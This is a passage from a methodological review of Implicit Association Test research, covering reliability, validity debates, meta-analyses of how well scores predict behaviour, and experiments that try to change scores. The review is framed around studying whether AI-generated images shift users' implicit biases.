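Noise is less of a problem in an experiment with random assignment. It raises some scores and lowers others in both groups, so it doesn't bias the difference between their averages. But it does spread the scores out more, which makes the effect size d smaller, because d is that difference divided by the spread.

Reliability is the share of the variance that is not noise. With a reliability of .50 and an observed standard deviation of 0.35, the standard deviation without noise would be 0.35 × √0.5, or about 0.25. Suppose an image generator's pictures produce a true shift of d = 0.20, which is 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 on the D scale. The two groups' averages still differ by 0.05, but the researcher has to divide by the larger, observed spread:

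d = 0.05 / 0.35 ≈ 0.14

In general, the observed d is the true d times the square root of the test's reliability. The number of participants an experiment needs is proportional to 1/d², so this experiment needs twice as many as it would with a noise-free test.

That calculation assumes reliability is low because the test is noisy. Reliability can also be low because people hardly differ from each other. If everybody had the same underlying score and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.25, reliability would be zero, but a shift of 0.05 would still give d = 0.20. Kvam and colleagues point out that methodologists have known since the 1970s that comparisons between conditions can work best when reliability is zero. A low test-retest correlation therefore doesn't show that a task is useless for experiments.

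Testing more people makes up for noise, but not for any extra caution that the pictures cause.

### How much of the score is attitude

A test can be repeatable without measuring what its users want. Schimmack makes this objection in *The Implicit Association Test: A Method in Search of a Construct* (2021), which reanalyses studies where the same people took several indirect measures and answered direct questions. Schimmack assumes that different measures agree because they reflect the same underlying attitude, and estimates how much of each score comes from that attitude. Replication Index's 2019 summary attributes about 20% of the variation in race IAT scores to racial preferences. The estimate for political orientation is 64%, and Schimmack found no clear evidence that the self-esteem IAT is valid. If we use 20% as the reliability in the formula for the standard error, with a standard deviation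 of 0.46, a person with a D of 0.30 could have a true score from −0.51 to 1.11.

Schimmack also doubts that there is a separate implicit attitude for the IAT to measure. If the IAT and evaluative priming both detected something that questionnaires miss, they should agree more closely with each other than with self-reports. But in the data presented in Schimmack's *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* (2021), race IAT scores correlated at .24 with priming and .31 with self-ratings, partly because priming is so noisy. Both correlations rise to about .37 after correcting for random error with Greenwald and Lai's figures and assuming an internal consistency of .90 for the self-ratings. This weakens the argument, but there is still no sign that the two indirect measures share anything that self-reports miss.

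The estimate of 20% depends on how the analyst treats agreement between similar tasks. Two versions of the IAT may agree only because they are the same kind of task. Replication Index's *Willful Incompetence* (2025) compares this to two thermometers left in the sun, which agree but are both wrong. When Schimmack allowed for this kind of agreement in data from a 2018 study, the share of valid variation in the race IAT fell from 43% to 22%, according to another Replication Index post.

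Vianello and Bar-Anan, who ran the 2018 study, reply in *Can the Implicit Association Test Measure Automatic Judgment?* (2021) that other choices, which they also base on theory, lead to different conclusions from the same data. Schimmack answers that their model is more complicated and fits the data less well. He also finds it odd that, in their model, an influence all IATs are supposed to share raises scores on the race test slightly but lowers them on the political one. These criticisms are fair, but they don't prove that Schimmack's model is right, because a model can fit well and still misidentify what the measures have in common.

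*Willful Incompetence* applies the same approach to a 2025 study by Axt and colleagues and finds a correlation of about .8 between what the indirect measures have in common and what the self-reports have in common. The overlap is large, but about a third of the variation is not shared.

Kurdi, Ratliff and Cunningham (2021), in *Can the Implicit Association Test Serve as a Valid Measure of Automatic Cognition?*, defend the test on different grounds. They say that much of human thought is automatic, and that indirect measures capture it by observing people under the conditions in which it occurs, such as a lack of intention or control. On this view, an IAT could be useful even if it measured the same attitude as a questionnaire, because it would show how that attitude operates when people have little time to think. They also argue that attitudes arise from an interaction between the person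 and the situation, in which case we shouldn't expect scores to stay the same.

Against this, Schimmack cites a study of more than 3,000 medical students who took a race IAT in their first year, their fourth year and the second year of their residency. The correlation was .37 between the first and second tests and .40 between the second and third. If people's attitudes had been drifting, the correlation should have been lowest between the first and third tests, which were about six years apart, but it was also .40. Schimmack also looked for short-term swings in attitude, which should make IAT scores and self-reports correlate more strongly when both are measured on the same occasion. The students' ratings of how warmly they felt towards each group correlated with their IAT scores at .19 to .20 on the same occasion and at .17 to .19 on different ones.

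The race IAT measures something that lasts for years, but much of the variation in its scores is temporary. The study can't show that this temporary variation is random error, because a passing influence on the IAT but not on the warmth ratings would produce the same correlations.

### Persons or situations

Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg proposed in 2017 that most of the systematic variation in scores comes from situations. In their view, a person's score depends largely on which ideas come to mind easily at that moment, which changes with the context. Averaging many people's scores cancels out these momentary differences, and what remains reflects the environment they share. Payne compares this to the "wisdom of crowds", where the average of many poor guesses can be accurate. The main evidence, according to Greenwald and Lai, is that white people's average race IAT scores in each US state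 were very stable over ten years, even though individuals' scores are not. Greenwald and Lai object that Payne and colleagues had not found a way to identify the situations that supposedly cause the variation.

Connor and Evers offer a simpler explanation in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)* (2020). They argue that people have their own levels of bias, that the test measures them badly, and that averaging the scores removes the error. In *Reply to Connor and Evers (2020)*, Payne and colleagues answer that this only restates their own model. Both sides accept that individual scores are unreliable and averages are stable, so they disagree mainly about what to call the thing being measured.

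A small calculation shows why stable averages can't settle the dispute. Suppose that differences between states account for only 2% of the variation in scores, and that researchers test two separate samples of 1,000 people in every state. The correlation between the two sets of state averages would be

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98/1000) ≈ .95

This is true whether the other 98% consists of personal attitudes, passing moods or random error.

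Testing the same people many times would help more. If each person's average settles at a different level, the test is picking up a lasting difference between people. Carpenter, Goedderz and Lai (2023), in *Individual Differences in Implicit Bias Can Be Measured Reliably*, recommend giving the same IAT more than once. If one test has a reliability of .50, the average of two tests on separate days should have a reliability of about .67, and the average of four about .80. Repeating the test in one sitting helps less, because the effects of that day influence every score. If roughly 50% of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between people, 30% from the day and 20% from noise in each test, two tests in a row would have a reliability of only .56, and adding more tests in that sitting could not raise it above .63. Kvam and colleagues see promise in repeated testing, but warn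 that it also gives people more chances to learn how to fake their scores.

The two accounts imply different effects of AI on scores. If scores mostly reflect what is on a person's mind at the moment of testing, twenty pictures of male physicists could easily raise D for a few minutes, and the effect should disappear once people think about something else. If scores reflect a stable attitude plus noise, a single session is less likely to change anything, and a real change would be more surprising and more important.

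### Whether better scoring helps

D is a difference between two speeds. People who are fast in one pairing tend to be fast in the other, so subtracting one speed from the other removes much of what is stable about a person and keeps the errors from both. For two measures that are equally variable and equally reliable,

reliability of the difference = (reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation)

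If two scores each have a reliability of .80 and correlate at .70, the difference between them has a reliability of only .33. Kvam and colleagues found an extreme case when they applied an ordinary diffusion model to the introversion IAT. People's response caution had a retest correlation of .64 in one pairing and .66 in the other, but the difference in caution between the pairings had a retest correlation of .11.

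Their own geometric similarity model avoids the subtraction by treating concepts as directions in space. On a race IAT, one line runs from Black to white and another from bad to good, and the angle between them represents how strongly a person associates race with good and bad. The model estimates this association as a single number from all the blocks, including the practice blocks that D leaves out. It separately estimates response caution and how fast the person processes words and faces.

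In their abstract, Kvam and colleagues report retest reliabilities of around .80 to .90 and blame the IAT's unreliability almost entirely on the way researchers analyse it. Their detailed results are more modest:

| Retest reliability | Introversion IAT | Race IAT |
|---|---|---|
| D score | .63 | .46 |
| Association in the geometric model | .77 | .56 |
| Response caution in the geometric model | .71 | .86 |

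The association estimate, the part most IAT users care about, doesn't reach .80 on either test. The comparison with D is also uneven, because the geometric model allows for random error within each session and a plain correlation between D scores does not. Dividing the D correlations by an internal consistency of .80 makes a similar allowance and raises them to .79 for introversion and .58 for race, about the same as the model's figures. The improvement may therefore come mainly from accounting for noise rather than from measuring the association better.

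Elder and colleagues applied two multinomial models to six sets of race IAT data from 2,036 people who had taken the test twice, between a few minutes and two years apart. In the Quad model, the ability to identify the correct key was moderately stable, at .52. The association between white people and good was less stable, at .32, and the association between Black people and bad was hardly stable, at .10. The stability of the ability to overcome an association was .16. In the other model, which separates responses into an automatic and a controlled part, stability was .23 for the automatic part and between .44 and .49 for the controlled part.

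To find out whether the estimates were too noisy, Elder and colleagues generated artificial responses from each person's estimates and checked whether the model could recover those estimates. Recovery was good for identifying the correct key (.87) and mediocre for the associations (.59), so noise could explain much of the instability. But in the largest dataset, 1,240 people took both tests in one browser session, and their associations correlated at only .10 to .14 between the two tests even though the Quad model recovered them well (.78 to .83). The researchers take this as a hint that the associations really do depend on the moment. If so, they should be less stable over longer gaps, but the data showed little sign of that. The recovery check also assumes that the Quad model correctly describes how people take the test, so it can't reveal an error in the model itself.

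On the race test, both the geometric and multinomial models gave more repeatable estimates of how carefully or accurately a person works than of the associations they bring to the task. Researchers who replace D with one of these models are unlikely to get an association estimate precise enough to track individuals.

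## Whether the scores predict how people behave

To find out whether the IAT predicts behaviour, researchers give people the test, record something else they do, and calculate the correlation between the two. They might record how far a white student sits from a Black stranger, or which job applicants a manager invites to an interview.

Psychologists have argued about the size of the correlation between scores and behaviour since at least 2009. Published averages range from .10 to .27. If scores and behaviour both follow bell curves, a correlation of .27 means that about 59% of people with above-average scores also discriminate more than average. At .10 the figure is 53%, and with no correlation it would be 50%.

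### Why the meta-analyses disagree

In 2009, Greenwald and colleagues combined 122 research reports on 14,900 people and found an average correlation of .274 between IAT scores and behaviour. Self-reports, available for most of the same samples, predicted behaviour better, at .361. These averages covered nine areas, including consumer choices, politics and alcohol use, but for behaviour towards Black and white people, the IAT predicted better (.236) than self-reports (.117). The researchers suggested that people adjust their answers on sensitive topics to make a good impression, which fitted the idea that the IAT detects prejudice people won't admit.

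Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, looked only at race and ethnicity. Across 46 reports, 27 of which were also in the 2009 analysis, they found an average correlation of about .14. They concluded that the IAT is little help in predicting who will discriminate against whom.

The two teams disagreed mainly about which correlations to count. The 2009 team counted a correlation only if a theory or the study's own authors gave a reason to expect one. Oswald and colleagues counted any correlation with an outcome that arguably measured discrimination. For example, one study had people judge a Black person's academic ability. The 2009 team counted the correlation between these judgements and an IAT on the stereotype that Black people are athletic rather than academic, but left out the correlation with an IAT on general liking for Black and white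 people. Oswald and colleagues included the latter.

In *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test*, Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015) measured how much the difference in inclusion rules affected the average correlation. The 100 correlations that both teams had used in the same form averaged .259. Another 52, which Oswald and colleagues had included but the 2009 rules would have excluded, averaged .025. Applying the 2009 rules to the 2013 data raised the average from .13 to .18, and to .20 for Black–white tests alone.

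They consider both rules justifiable. The 2009 rule suits someone who wants to know whether the IAT works where theory predicts it should, although researchers can persuade themselves after seeing the results that they had expected them. The broader rule is safer for judging whether a change in scores will affect a behaviour nobody has studied yet.

Under the broader rule, race IAT scores also had no relation to how people judged or treated white people (−.02 across 33 correlations), although the score depends as much on associations with white people as on associations with Black people. In *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures*, which covered ten topics and more than 100,000 volunteers, Axt, Buttrick and Feng (2023) similarly found that an IAT with only the stigmatised group predicted outcomes better than the standard version, and that associations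 with the other group weakened the prediction. However, all the outcomes were self-reported, such as support for a policy or how people expected to feel when they met a member of the group.

*Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018) is the largest meta-analysis. It covers behaviour towards social groups of every kind, including women, older people and people with mental illness. The researchers kept weak studies in, even one that used racial bias to predict smoking, to get a conservative estimate. The average correlation between test scores and behaviour was .10.

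| | 2009 | 2013 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 122 | 46 | 217 |
| People | 14,900 | 5,433 | 36,071 |
| Topics | nine areas, from race to consumer choice | race and ethnicity | social groups of all kinds |
| Correlations counted | those with a reason to expect them | any with a measure of discrimination | any with behaviour towards a group |
| Average for the IAT | .27 | .14 | .10 |

Kurdi and colleagues warn against relying on any single average because the results varied widely. They estimate that the true correlation in a new study could plausibly lie between −.14 and .32. Thirteen studies that met all their criteria for good method had an average correlation of .37, while six that scored low on those criteria averaged .02. The thirteen had set out to test the link with behaviour, used a standard IAT or a close variant with opposite attributes such as "fat" and "thin", and compared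 how people treated two groups instead of looking at one.

The .37 is probably too high, because the researchers chose these criteria after seeing that they were associated with larger correlations. They also acknowledge that some authors may have made the link with behaviour their main topic only after finding one. Another criterion was how closely the test matched the behaviour. This criterion made a difference when the raters knew the results, but not when a rater who hadn't seen them judged the match.

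Most of the individual studies were far too small to be informative. The median sample was 40 people, which is enough to reliably detect a correlation of .43, but detecting a correlation of .10 takes 782 people.

Two further results matter for AI experiments about gender and science. In the larger set of studies, IATs on stereotypes and IATs on liking and disliking predicted behaviour equally well, each with an average correlation of .10. Oswald and colleagues had found a gap between them (.03 for stereotypes, .16 for liking and disliking), but there is no longer much reason to think that stereotype tests are worse. Kurdi and colleagues also found that the IAT predicted deliberate behaviour as well as it predicted spontaneous behaviour. This makes it harder to explain a missing effect on hiring decisions by saying that implicit attitudes only influence things like posture and eye contact.

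### Whether small correlations matter

Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek argued in 2015 that even correlations of this size can have large consequences for society. They imagined a police force in which officers' race IAT scores correlate at .148 with how much more often they stop Black people than white people. Using figures from New York, they compared a force whose officers all score one standard deviation below average with a force whose officers all score one standard deviation above. In the lower-scoring force, the gap between stops of Black people and stops of white people would be smaller by 9,976 stops a year, or 5.7% of all stops.

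This calculation treats the correlation as an effect. Replication Index objects to this under the heading "Measures are not Causes", because a test can predict behaviour without causing it. The estimate also uses the variation between 76 precincts as its figure for the variation between officers, which may be larger or smaller.

Their other argument is that small differences add up with repetition. Suppose members of one group have a 99% chance of passing each hurdle and members of another have a 98% chance. The correlation between group membership and passing a single hurdle is just .041, but after 25 hurdles, 78% of the first group and only 60% of the second have passed them all.

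The arithmetic is right, and it shows that small acts of discrimination add up. But .041 is a correlation between a person's group and how that person fares, whereas the meta-analyses report a correlation between a decision-maker's score and that decision-maker's behaviour. If every manager in a country favoured men equally, discrimination could be severe and yet no test score would correlate with it, because the managers would not differ. Kurdi and colleagues overlook this when they estimate that a correlation of .10 between implicit gender bias and hiring decisions would give men 3.36 million of 5.7 million jobs. Their conversion works only if .10 is the correlation between an applicant's gender and being hired.

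Oswald and colleagues replied in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* that IAT scores do not predict discrimination well, however one codes and analyses the studies. They consider the significance of these small effects for society unknown.

### The 2026 adversarial collaboration

*On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (Axt, Connor and colleagues, 2026) is an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design and run a study together. The team includes co-authors of all three meta-analyses. They tested 2,114 white Americans with four indirect measures of racial attitudes: the standard IAT, the single-category IAT, evaluative priming and the Affect Misattribution Procedure. Participants also completed four self-report measures and four laboratory tasks meant to reveal discrimination, including one about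 trusting a partner with money.

Race IAT scores correlated only weakly with the four behavioural tasks, at .03, .14, .05 and .11, according to Replication Index. Plain correlations cannot separate a weak link from poor measurement, so the collaborators used structural equation modelling, which estimates what several measures of the same thing have in common and sets aside what is peculiar to each. They could then relate what the indirect measures shared to what the behavioural tasks shared, while accounting for what the self-reports shared.

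The last step is important because a noisy test can seem to add information when it doesn't. Feraco (2025), in *On the predictive power of implicit measures of racial attitudes*, demonstrates this with 1,000 simulated people who each have a single racial attitude, which a questionnaire and an indirect test both measure imperfectly. In an ordinary regression, both measures appear to predict behaviour independently, even though the indirect test is only a second noisy measure of the same attitude.

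The collaborators also ran a multiverse analysis, which repeats an analysis with many different defensible choices, and the conclusion stayed the same. Self-reports explained about 45% of the variance in discrimination, and the indirect measures explained about 2.5% beyond that.

The second figure refers to what the four behavioural tasks have in common, so it does not mean that a questionnaire can predict nearly half of what a person will do in a given task. The abstract describes the tasks' internal reliability as weak, so much of what people did in any one task was noise or specific to that task. Suppose the common part accounts for 20% of the differences between people on one task. Self-reports would then explain 0.45 × 0.20 = 9% of those differences, which corresponds to a correlation of .30. The indirect measures would add 0.025 × 0.20 = 0.5%, or a correlation of about .07.

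Self-reports may predict behaviour better partly because of the laboratory setting. Kurdi and colleagues found that they were better predictors when participants could tell that a study was about discrimination. The expected correlation rose from .07 in studies where this was hard to notice to .17 where it was obvious. People who recognise what a task measures can act in line with the opinions they have just given. But the gap between 45% and 2.5% is probably too wide for this to explain all of it.

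Some evidence suggested that the indirect measures predicted behaviour better among people who scored relatively low on executive function (the ability to control one's attention and impulses) and on motivation to control prejudice. This fits the old theory that an automatic reaction guides behaviour unless a person has both the ability and the wish to correct it, though the collaborators claim only "some support" for it. The pattern is harder to reconcile with the 2018 finding that the IAT predicts controllable behaviour just as well as spontaneous behaviour.

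The researchers accept that the results can be read optimistically or pessimistically. The optimistic reading is that a large study, run partly by sceptics, found a link between indirect measures and discrimination that self-reports did not explain. The pessimistic reading is that the link is tiny, and that anyone who wants to predict discrimination should just ask people about their attitudes. The researchers all want future work to study organisations that hold people accountable for their decisions. People there may have more reason than this study's participants to hide their views, and also more reason to keep those views from affecting what they do.

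### Whether the 2.5% is real

Critics argue that even this small contribution depends on how the researchers set up their model. Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025) points out that the overlap among the four indirect measures came mostly from the two IATs. Evaluative priming contributed almost nothing, and the Affect Misattribution Procedure contributed little. The researchers nevertheless assumed in their model that the two IATs agreed only because of the attitude, not because they are the same kind of task.

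With that assumption, the correlation between implicit and explicit attitudes was .41. When the critic instead assumed that the IAT and the Affect Misattribution Procedure were equally valid, the correlation rose to about .74. This alternative is reasonable because the two procedures predicted behaviour about equally well. Even then, the data did not quite support treating implicit and explicit attitudes as one.

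Feraco instead adds a general racial attitude that influences both the indirect measures and the self-reports. The specific contribution of the indirect measures then falls to .09 and is no longer statistically significant. As printed, however, the model has to estimate eight unknowns, while the relations among the implicit attitude, the explicit attitude and discrimination provide only six numbers, too few to determine them. The .09 therefore deserves little weight. The simulation is more persuasive, because structural equation modelling can remove the noise in each questionnaire but not a bias that all four share, such as reluctance to admit prejudice. If such a bias exists, the indirect measures could still be picking up some of the attitude that the questionnaires were meant to capture.

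So 2.5% is probably closer to an upper limit than to a middle estimate of what these measures add on race.

### From a change in score to a change in behaviour

Suppose an image generator's pictures raise viewers' IAT scores by 0.10 standard deviations. The figure of 2.5% gives a rough idea of what this could do to their behaviour. The square root of the variance explained is the corresponding correlation:

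√0.025 ≈ 0.16

If that link were wholly causal, the expected change in behaviour would be

0.16 × 0.10 = 0.016 standard deviations

If a manager were equally likely to choose a man or a woman, a shift in behaviour of 0.016 standard deviations would change about six of every 1,000 decisions. A researcher would need roughly 61,000 people in each group to detect that shift directly. Even if the pictures moved scores by 0.50 standard deviations, behaviour would move by only 0.08.

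Small effects can matter when enough people make enough decisions, as Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek argued. An effect of about 6.4 in 1,000 would amount to about 6,400 in a million. But this assumes that the link between scores and behavior is causal, which is generous for several reasons.

The correlation compares different people, whereas the pictures change the same person's score. Children with bigger feet read better because they are older, but bigger feet would not improve anyone's reading. People with high race IAT scores may likewise differ from people with low scores in where they grew up, their friends or their politics. Self-reports account for some of these differences, but surely not all. To find out whether changing a score changes behaviour, researchers have to change the score in an experiment and then observe behaviour.

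The calculation also assumes that the pictures changed the part of the score that predicts behaviour. If viewers only became more careful in one pairing, the change in score may not affect what they do outside the test. The calculation further assumes that the change lasts until the viewer next makes a decision about a man or a woman, which could be days later.

Measurement error also affects this estimate. If the scores have a reliability of .50, an observed shift of 0.10 means a shift of 0.10 / √0.50 ≈ 0.14 in the underlying attitude, and the predicted change in behaviour would be about 0.022. But a single task also measures behaviour imperfectly. If only 20% of the differences in behaviour on that task reflect a general tendency to discriminate, the visible change would shrink to 0.022 × √0.20 ≈ 0.01.

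All these figures come from studies of white Americans' racial attitudes that used laboratory tasks. Nobody has done a comparable study on gender and science, so the link there could be stronger or weaker.

### Why averages for whole regions predict better

Kurdi and colleagues note that regional averages tend to correlate more strongly with outcomes than individual scores do. In countries with stronger implicit gender stereotypes, girls do worse relative to boys on a standardised eighth-grade test. In US regions with higher average race IAT scores, police use more lethal force against Black people.

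Much of the difference in strength comes from averaging. Suppose regions account for just 2% of the variation in people's scores and 2% of the variation in their behaviour, and that these two regional influences correlate at .70. Within a region, score and behaviour have nothing to do with each other. Across all individuals, the correlation is then

0.70 × √(0.02 × 0.02) = 0.014

which is practically zero. Now suppose researchers average the scores of 1,000 people in each region and compare these averages with accurate regional figures for behaviour. Personal differences almost cancel out, and the correlation between regions is

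0.70 × √(0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98/1000)) ≈ 0.68

Both calculations use the same people's scores and behaviour. Researchers who saw only the regional figure might conclude that the IAT predicts behaviour very well, even though in this example a person's score barely predicts what that person will do.

Regional scores and outcomes can also have a common cause. Kurdi and colleagues mention that US states with a larger share of Black residents have higher average race bias, and such states may also differ in their history, segregation and policing. A country with few women in science might have both stronger stereotypes and schools that encourage girls less. Outcomes could also influence scores, if people who see few female scientists come to associate science with men. And a region's average comes from whoever took an IAT there, who are mostly not the people who cause the outcome, such as the officers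 involved in police shootings.

Payne and colleagues argue that average scores reflect a shared environment, but showing one person twenty pictures of male physicists does not change that environment. An image generator with millions of users might become part of the environment and raise a whole country's average score. Even then, we could not use the correlation between countries to predict how girls' test results would change, because those countries also differ in their schools, job markets and family policies, which the pictures would not directly affect.

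## What earlier attempts to change the scores achieved

In the 1990s, many psychologists thought that automatic associations barely changed, and John Bargh called them a "cognitive monster". Around 2000, experimenters began to report that a few minutes of looking at pictures or imagining a scene could move scores on indirect measures, at least for a short time. Hundreds of similar experiments followed. Looking at an image generator's pictures is a similar brief experience, so the earlier results are a good guide to what AI experiments are likely to find.

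### Two contests

Lai, Marini and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*, invited research teams to compete to bring the average score on a race IAT closest to zero. Each team submitted an intervention that most people could finish within five minutes. The 17,021 participants were non-Black US residents who volunteered on the Project Implicit website. Across four studies, they were randomly assigned to one of 17 interventions or to none before taking the test. Teams could revise their entries between studies or drop out. For comparison, the organisers also taught one group how to fake the test.

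Eight of the 17 interventions reduced the preference for white over Black people. The most effective was a story in which a white man beats up the reader and a Black man comes to the rescue. In the last of the four studies, people who read it averaged a D of 0.16, compared with 0.42 in the control group. The other nine interventions had effects close to zero. They included imagining a pleasant meeting with a Black stranger, describing how a Black person in a photograph must feel, and watching a video of a man dancing with people all over the world. In one study, writing an essay in favour of treating everyone equally raised scores slightly (d = 0.19).

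Most of the successful interventions also included instructions on what to think during the test. Readers of the story had to keep it in mind during the IAT and were told that the test was supposed to affirm the links between white and bad and between Black and good. Four others had similar instructions. The remaining three had people practise pairing Black faces with good words. An AI experiment that only shows people pictures should therefore produce a smaller effect than these interventions did.

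The results for one entry also varied widely. A story set after a nuclear war, in which participants met their helpful friends, most of whom were Black, had little effect (d = 0.12). When the team added white enemies, the effect rose to 0.73, perhaps because the IAT compares two groups and the story now influenced views of both. In the next study, with more than twice as many people and faces chosen to strengthen the contrast, the effect fell to 0.21.

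In a second paper of the same name, Lai, Skinner and colleagues (2016) retested the eight successful interventions and the faking instructions on 6,321 students. The students took an IAT straight after the intervention and again after an average of about three days in the first study and two in the second. The table gives the effect sizes d, where positive numbers mean a weaker preference for white people.

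| Intervention | At once, 2014 | At once, 2016 | Later, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story of a white attacker and a Black rescuer | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Dodgeball with Black teammates against unfair white opponents | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Practising the IAT with admired Black and notorious white people | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Planning to think "good" at the sight of a Black face | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
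| Pressing a key when a Black face appears with a good word | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Reading and writing in favour of multiculturalism | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear war story with Black friends and white enemies | 0.28 | 0.32 | −0.02 |
| Seeing Black faces with good words and white faces with bad ones | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Instructions for faking | 0.39 | 1.03 | 0.03 |

The immediate effects of the real interventions were almost the same in 2016 as in 2014. This is reassuring because some groups in the 2014 contest lost more participants than others, which can undo the benefit of random assignment. There was no sign of this problem in 2016.

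After the delay, the effects had almost disappeared. The plan to think "good" still had an effect of 0.12, but Lai and colleagues regard it as a probable false positive because they ran so many tests. Students who came back sooner showed no more lasting change than those who came back later, so the effects had probably gone within a day or so. The margins of error allow for small lasting effects, up to about 0.24 in the best case.

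The faking instructions had the largest immediate effect in 2016, so a big change in D does not guarantee that an attitude has changed. In the second study, the control group's average fell from 0.58 on the first IAT to 0.48 on the next, which gives an idea of the size of the practice effect. The drop was about a quarter of a standard deviation, roughly what the weaker interventions achieved.

*Stability and Change in Implicit Bias* (2019) suggests another explanation for why the effects faded. It reanalyzed the second study, with 4,842 students on 18 campuses, and found that campus averages returned to their earlier levels while individual students' scores did not. This fits the idea that scores mostly reflect people's surroundings, but noise in the individual scores would produce the same pattern.

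### What 492 studies add up to

*A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 randomised experiments with 87,418 participants, on topics from racism to drinking and dieting. About two thirds of the samples took an IAT. The experiments compared many different procedures, sometimes three or more at once, so the researchers used network meta-analysis. Unlike an ordinary meta-analysis, which averages studies that all make the same comparison, this method can also compare two procedures through a third that both were tested against.

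Suppose some experiments find that pictures of female physicists lower scores by 0.20 compared with neutral pictures. Others find that an instruction to avoid bias lowers them by 0.30, also compared with neutral pictures. We can then estimate the difference between the pictures and the instruction even if nobody has tested them against each other:

0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10

If each of the first two estimates has a standard error (a measure of its uncertainty) of 0.05, the indirect estimate has one of

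√(0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.07

Suppose another experiment does test them against each other and finds a difference of 0.16, also with a standard error of 0.07. The two estimates get equal weight, so the combined estimate is 0.13, and its standard error falls to 0.05.

The subtraction is valid only if the two sets of experiments are comparable. If one tested students and the other pensioners, the 0.10 might reflect the difference in age. Forscher and colleagues checked for such inconsistencies and found no significant ones. But few studies directly compared two different kinds of procedure, so the ranking below depends mostly on indirect comparisons. Negative numbers in the ranking mean less bias than in a neutral condition.

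| Procedure | Average effect | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Giving people a goal of showing less bias | −0.29 | yes |
| Weakening the association directly, for example with pictures of admired Black people | −0.23 | yes |
| Weakening it indirectly, for example by taking a Black person's perspective | −0.23 | yes |
| Negative mood | −0.12 | no |
| Positive mood | −0.06 | no |
| Affirming people's sense of their own worth | −0.02 | no |
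| Threat, for example by reminding people of death | 0.08 | no |
| Giving people a goal of showing more bias | 0.14 | yes |
| Strengthening the association indirectly | 0.14 | yes |
| Strengthening the association directly | 0.21 | yes |
| Mental load, for example remembering a long number | 0.24 | yes |

Every average effect is below 0.30. An image generator that draws only male physicists would count as strengthening an association directly. The average effect of doing so was 0.25 in studies that used an IAT but only 0.08 in studies that used other indirect measures. Results did not differ significantly between evaluations and stereotypes.

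The true effects varied widely from study to study around these averages, with a standard deviation of about 0.31 after allowing for chance. If they follow a bell curve around an average of 0.21, about one in four experiments meant to strengthen an association would weaken it, while a few would have effects above 0.7. A surprisingly large AI effect is therefore possible, but it needs to be replicated before anyone treats it as typical.

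Some of the variation comes from who took part. Indirect procedures lowered scores by 0.28 among students and 0.08 among other people. This may explain why taking another person's perspective failed in the 2014 contest, whose participants were volunteers from the general public. Because 81.8% of the samples consisted entirely of students, an AI experiment that recruits ordinary internet users may find smaller effects than the averages suggest.

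The averages are probably also too high. Small studies found larger effects than big ones, as we would expect if small studies with disappointing results often go unreported. Non-significant results appeared only about 37% as often as they should have. The meta-analysis included unpublished studies, and their effects did not differ significantly from those of published studies. The problem may therefore begin before publication, for example when researchers try several analyses and report only the one that shows an effect.

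Nearly all the experiments also measured change only within the first few minutes. Only 17 of the 571 samples went through a procedure lasting more than one session, and only 38 took an indirect measure after a delay. In 2016, Lai and colleagues counted 22 experiments that had tested for lasting change. Nine found it, seven did not, and six had mixed results. Lasting change may therefore be possible, but the literature offers no reliable way to produce it.

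### Why behaviour hardly changed

Ninety-four of the samples also completed a behavioural task, though some tasks measured only hypothetical or intended behaviour. Procedures that directly weakened an association had an effect of 0.10 on behaviour, which Forscher and colleagues call trivial. Threat had a larger effect on behaviour (0.39, from only six procedures) but almost none on the indirect measures in the same analysis (0.05), so a procedure can evidently change what people do without changing their scores.

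The researchers also tested for mediation, which means that a procedure changes behaviour *by* changing the score. They multiplied the procedure's effect on the score by the score's relation to behaviour. For example, an effect of d = 0.23 corresponds to a correlation of about .11 between being in the treated group and the score. In these studies, scores and behaviour correlated at .09 on average. If that link were entirely causal, the mediated effect would be roughly

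0.11 × 0.09 ≈ 0.01

In the 63 samples with enough data, Forscher and colleagues found no mediated effect distinguishable from zero. The test is better at ruling out a strong causal link than a weak one.

The researchers consider several explanations. Some of the behaviours may have had little to do with the association. For race, they included behaviours ranging from how close people sat to a Black person to whether they donated to children in South African or Colombian slums. A procedure's side effects could also have pushed behaviour the other way and cancelled out the benefit. But nobody has identified such a side effect, and hidden influences usually make mediation look stronger than it is.

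Weak measures are a more plausible explanation. Random error in an IAT can hide a link between a change in associations and a change in behaviour. It can't explain why behaviour barely changed, but poor behavioural tasks might. Many studies recorded a single act, with no evidence that the person would repeat it. Many procedures may also never have changed associations. Some told people how to produce a particular score, and there is no reason to expect that to change their behaviour.

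The most far-reaching possibility is that automatic associations do not cause behaviour at all. Forscher and colleagues compare them to a scar left by ideas that a society repeatedly pairs. If so, scores could still help predict how common a behaviour is in a population, but changing the scores would not change the behaviour. The researchers concede that this theory is incomplete because it doesn't explain why some associations are much more closely related to behaviour and stated opinions than others.

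Experiments on new attitudes also count against it. In 2012, Smith, Ratliff and Nosek told participants that either Democrats or Republicans had proposed an unfamiliar policy. The label changed implicit attitudes to the policy, and that change accounted for the change in explicit attitudes, both immediately and five days later. The meta-analysis left out studies like this because it covered only associations that people already had. Perhaps an AI system can shift implicit attitudes more easily, and with greater effect, when the subject is new to the user. But the experiment measured opinions, not behaviour, and a stereotype about men and science is already familiar to almost everyone.

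We can't tell from the evidence whether the measures are too weak or there is no causal link. Either way, a researcher who finds that AI output changes IAT scores cannot infer that it also changes how people behave.

### Which part of performance the interventions moved

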